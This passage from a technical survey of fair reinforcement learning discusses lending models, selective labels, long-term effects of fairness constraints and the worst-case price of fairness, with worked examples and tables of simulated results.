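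Wen and colleagues use a simpler method. The lender first explores with a policy that gives the same expected benefit in every state and is therefore always fair. Then it estimates the transitions and switches once to the best policy in the estimated model, with tolerance ε/2. Approving half of all applicants at random is a suitable exploration policy, but approving everyone is not, because the policy must try every action in every state.

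The final policy has a gap of at most ε, and its reward is within ε of the reward of the best policy with a gap of at most ε/4. This bound doesn't include the difference between the best rewards at tolerances ε and ε/4. In the example with equal time in state 2, that difference is 0.03, since the best average reward is 1.34 at a tolerance of 0.08 and 1.31 at 0.02.

Each of these guarantees holds with high probability:

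| Method | Needed at the start | Gap while learning | Total reward lost over K episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | A policy with equal expected benefit in every state that tries every action | At most ε | Grows like K^(2/3), measured against a stricter standard |
| Deng and colleagues | No fair policy, but every transition must be possible | Shrinks like k^(−1/3) | Grows like K^(2/3) |
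| Satija and colleagues | A policy with known gap ε₀ < ε | At most ε | Grows like √K |
| *Group Fairness in Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* | The same, for every task | At most ε in every task | Grows like √K |

The limits can also be unknown. A self-driving car in a foreign country, for example, may have to learn what counts as safe there. Zuo and He (2025), in *Ensuring Safety in an Uncertain Environment*, estimate each limit from recent episodes, then add or subtract a margin of error to get a cautious limit and a generous one. The cautious limits give a smaller feasible set than the generous limits, and with high probability the true feasible set lies between the two. When it does, every policy in the smaller set is safe, and if the larger set is empty, the true problem has no solution. Both the lost reward and the total violation grow like the square root of the number of episodes,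 provided that some policy meets the estimated limits with room to spare.

### Labels that exist only for approved applicants

Deng and colleagues assume that the training data show whether every applicant was qualified. In practice, a bank learns whether someone repays only if it gives them a loan. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels*, show that measuring fairness on the approved applicants alone can be badly misleading. Among those applicants, every group's approval rate is 100%, so the measured gap in equality of opportunity is always zero. Equality of approval rates among all applicants avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on who is qualified.

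One remedy is to predict the missing labels, but prediction errors can hide a real gap. Suppose 60% of group α and 50% of group β are qualified, and the bank rejects 40% of each group. If its model overestimates the qualified share among group β's rejected applicants by 25 percentage points, the estimate for the whole group is 0.4 × 25 = 10 points too high, and the gap seems to vanish.

In general, the distortion depends on each group's rejection rate multiplied by the prediction error among its rejected applicants. Valdrighi and colleagues prove that the true gap of this kind is at most ω if the measured gap and the distortion are each at most ω/2. The bank can estimate the error among rejected applicants from past borrowers, giving more weight to those who resemble the rejected. This works only if every kind of applicant the bank might reject previously had some chance of approval, which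 is another reason for an approval floor.

Their algorithm adds the predictions, a penalty on the measured gap and a term that discourages the policy from separating approved and rejected applicants too sharply. In a simulated lending problem with ten credit scores and a tolerance of 0.05 on equality of opportunity, ten runs gave these averages. The lender starts with resources of 1,000:

| Method | True gap | Lender's resources |
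|---|---|---|
| PPO, a standard learning algorithm without a fairness term | 0.38 | 1,625 |
| POCAR, a fairness method that measures approved applicants only | 0.37 | 1,627 |
| ELBERT, another such method | 0.30 | 1,630 |
| FOCOPS, a method for constrained MDPs | 0.41 | 1,627 |
| POCAR with access to all labels | 0.05 | 1,157 |
| New algorithm | 0.03 | 1,246 |

The fairness methods that measured only approved applicants did little better than the algorithm with no fairness term, since the gap they were trying to reduce was always zero. The new algorithm was fair, but the lender's gain fell from about 625 to about 246, which was still more than POCAR earned with access to all labels. In a simulated school admissions problem, where the aim was for both groups to be equally qualified, no method got the gap below the tolerance of 0.05, and the best reached 0.12.

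### A model that leaves out the future

A lender can also have accurate probabilities for today's loans and still choose a bad policy because it ignores how the loans affect borrowers. This concern dates to 2018, when Lydia Liu and colleagues showed that enforcing demographic parity or equality of opportunity one step at a time can leave a disadvantaged group worse off than it would be under a lender that only maximises profit.

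Suppose that a repaid loan earns the bank 1 and raises the borrower's credit score by 1 point, while a default loses the bank 4 and lowers the score by 2. Group α is 80% of the population. In group α, 60% of people repay with probability 0.9 and the rest with probability 0.5. In group β, only 20% repay with probability 0.9. Left alone, the bank lends to the reliable borrowers only. Under parity, the best approval rate for the bank is 0.6 in both groups, because lending to all the reliable members of the large group is worth some losses in the small one:

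| Policy | Approval rate, α | Approval rate, β | Average profit | Score change, α | Score change, β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profit only | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.26 | +0.42 | +0.14 |
| Best with equal rates | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.14 | +0.42 | −0.06 |

Parity triples group β's approval rate and lowers its average score. The extra loans go to people who default half the time, and each lowers the borrower's score by half a point on average. One could add a constraint for each group that requires the change in its average score to be at least as high as under the profit-only policy. In this example, those constraints cannot be met together with parity, because group α needs an approval rate of 0.6 to meet its constraint and group β needs 0.2.

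Wen and colleagues used their loan model, where the state counts repayments and defaults, to test what a lender loses by ignoring such feedback. They estimated the starting population and the repayment rates from FICO data, with White applicants as the majority and Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants as the minority. They set several other parameters by hand, including how much a denial hurts an applicant's later ability to repay. Since the model has infinitely many states, they used a search method instead of the linear program. The search samples many policies, simulates them, and moves towards the highest-earning of those that meet the tolerance of 0.1.

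They compared their method with three others. A race-blind lender has no fairness requirement and ignores the group label. An "optimistic" lender imposes parity as if its decisions never changed the population. A "conservative" lender assumes that the population could change in any way, so it gives everyone the same chance of a loan.

| Lender | Reward under demographic parity | Gap | Reward under equality of opportunity | Gap |
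|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race-blind | 10.43 | 0.42 | 10.43 | 0.37 |
| Optimistic | 10.41 | 0.14 | 10.43 | 0.11 |
| Accounts for changes | 10.40 | 0.10 | 10.43 | 0.10 |
| Conservative | 10.00 | 0 | 10.00 | 0 |

Accounting for changes in the population reduced the gap from 0.42 to 0.10 and lowered the bank's reward by 0.3%, compared with 4% for the conservative lender. The optimistic lender exceeded the tolerance both times, but only narrowly for equality of opportunity. These differences depend on the hand-set parameters, and the authors say they wanted to study the effect of ignoring dynamics, not a real bank.

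Later work has qualified the 2018 result in both directions. Using simulations, D'Amour and colleagues found in 2020 that even a one-step-ahead analysis isn't enough to predict long-term effects. Mouzannar and colleagues worked out when affirmative action improves long-run outcomes despite short-term losses. Blandin and Kash's combined objective can rule out the kind of harm in the example.

### The price of fairness

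The price of fairness is the share of the best reward that a decision maker gives up to be fair. For any one model, solving two linear programs gives its exact value. In the example with equal time in state 2, it is 1 − 1.30/1.35, or 3.7%.

Jabbari and Wang (2026), in *Price of Fairness in Short-Term and Long-Term Algorithmic Selections*, ask how high the price of fairness can get in the worst case. They require the two groups' average scores to differ by at most ε after the decisions, which is different from requiring equal approval rates. With a single round of decisions, the price can be as high as 1 minus a multiple of ε, so the worst-case price approaches 1 as ε approaches 0.

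Suppose, for example, that everyone in group α would repay and everyone in group β would default, although their scores are almost identical. Each repaid loan raises the borrower's score by 0.1. If the groups' average scores may differ by only 0.01, the bank can lend to just a tenth of group α, and it can't close the gap by lending to group β, whose scores would fall. It therefore gives up 90% of its profit. Jabbari and Wang prove that the loss can be this large even when the two groups' score distributions are nearly the same, provided that the bank never makes loans that hurt both itself and the borrower.

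Over many rounds, the bank may lose little profit by lending to everyone whose score is expected to rise, including people on whom it loses money at first. Scores in both groups move towards the maximum, where loans are most profitable, so the early losses matter less over time. The theorems need strong assumptions, though. In one version, defaults must be very rare among the people the bank lends to, and the chance of default must fall by at least two thirds with each rise in score. The tolerance must also be large enough to absorb the scores of people whom no loan would help, because the policy never lends to them.

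They also simulated a million people over 100 rounds. Although the repayment probabilities broke one of the assumptions, the investment policy narrowed the gap between the groups and earned more than three alternatives, including one that maximised immediate profit.

The two-state example behaves the same way. As γ rises from 0.5 to 0.9 and 0.99, the price of equal time in state 2 falls from 3.7% to 1.5% and 0.2%, because group β's failed attempts only delay its arrival. But Jabbari and Wang assume that people with the same score are equally likely to repay in both groups. A lasting difference between the groups can keep the price high. Suppose members of group β also slip back from state 2 to state 1 with probability 0.2 at each step. Even as γ approaches 1, they can spend at most 77% of their time in state 2, and the price of equal time approaches 8.7%.
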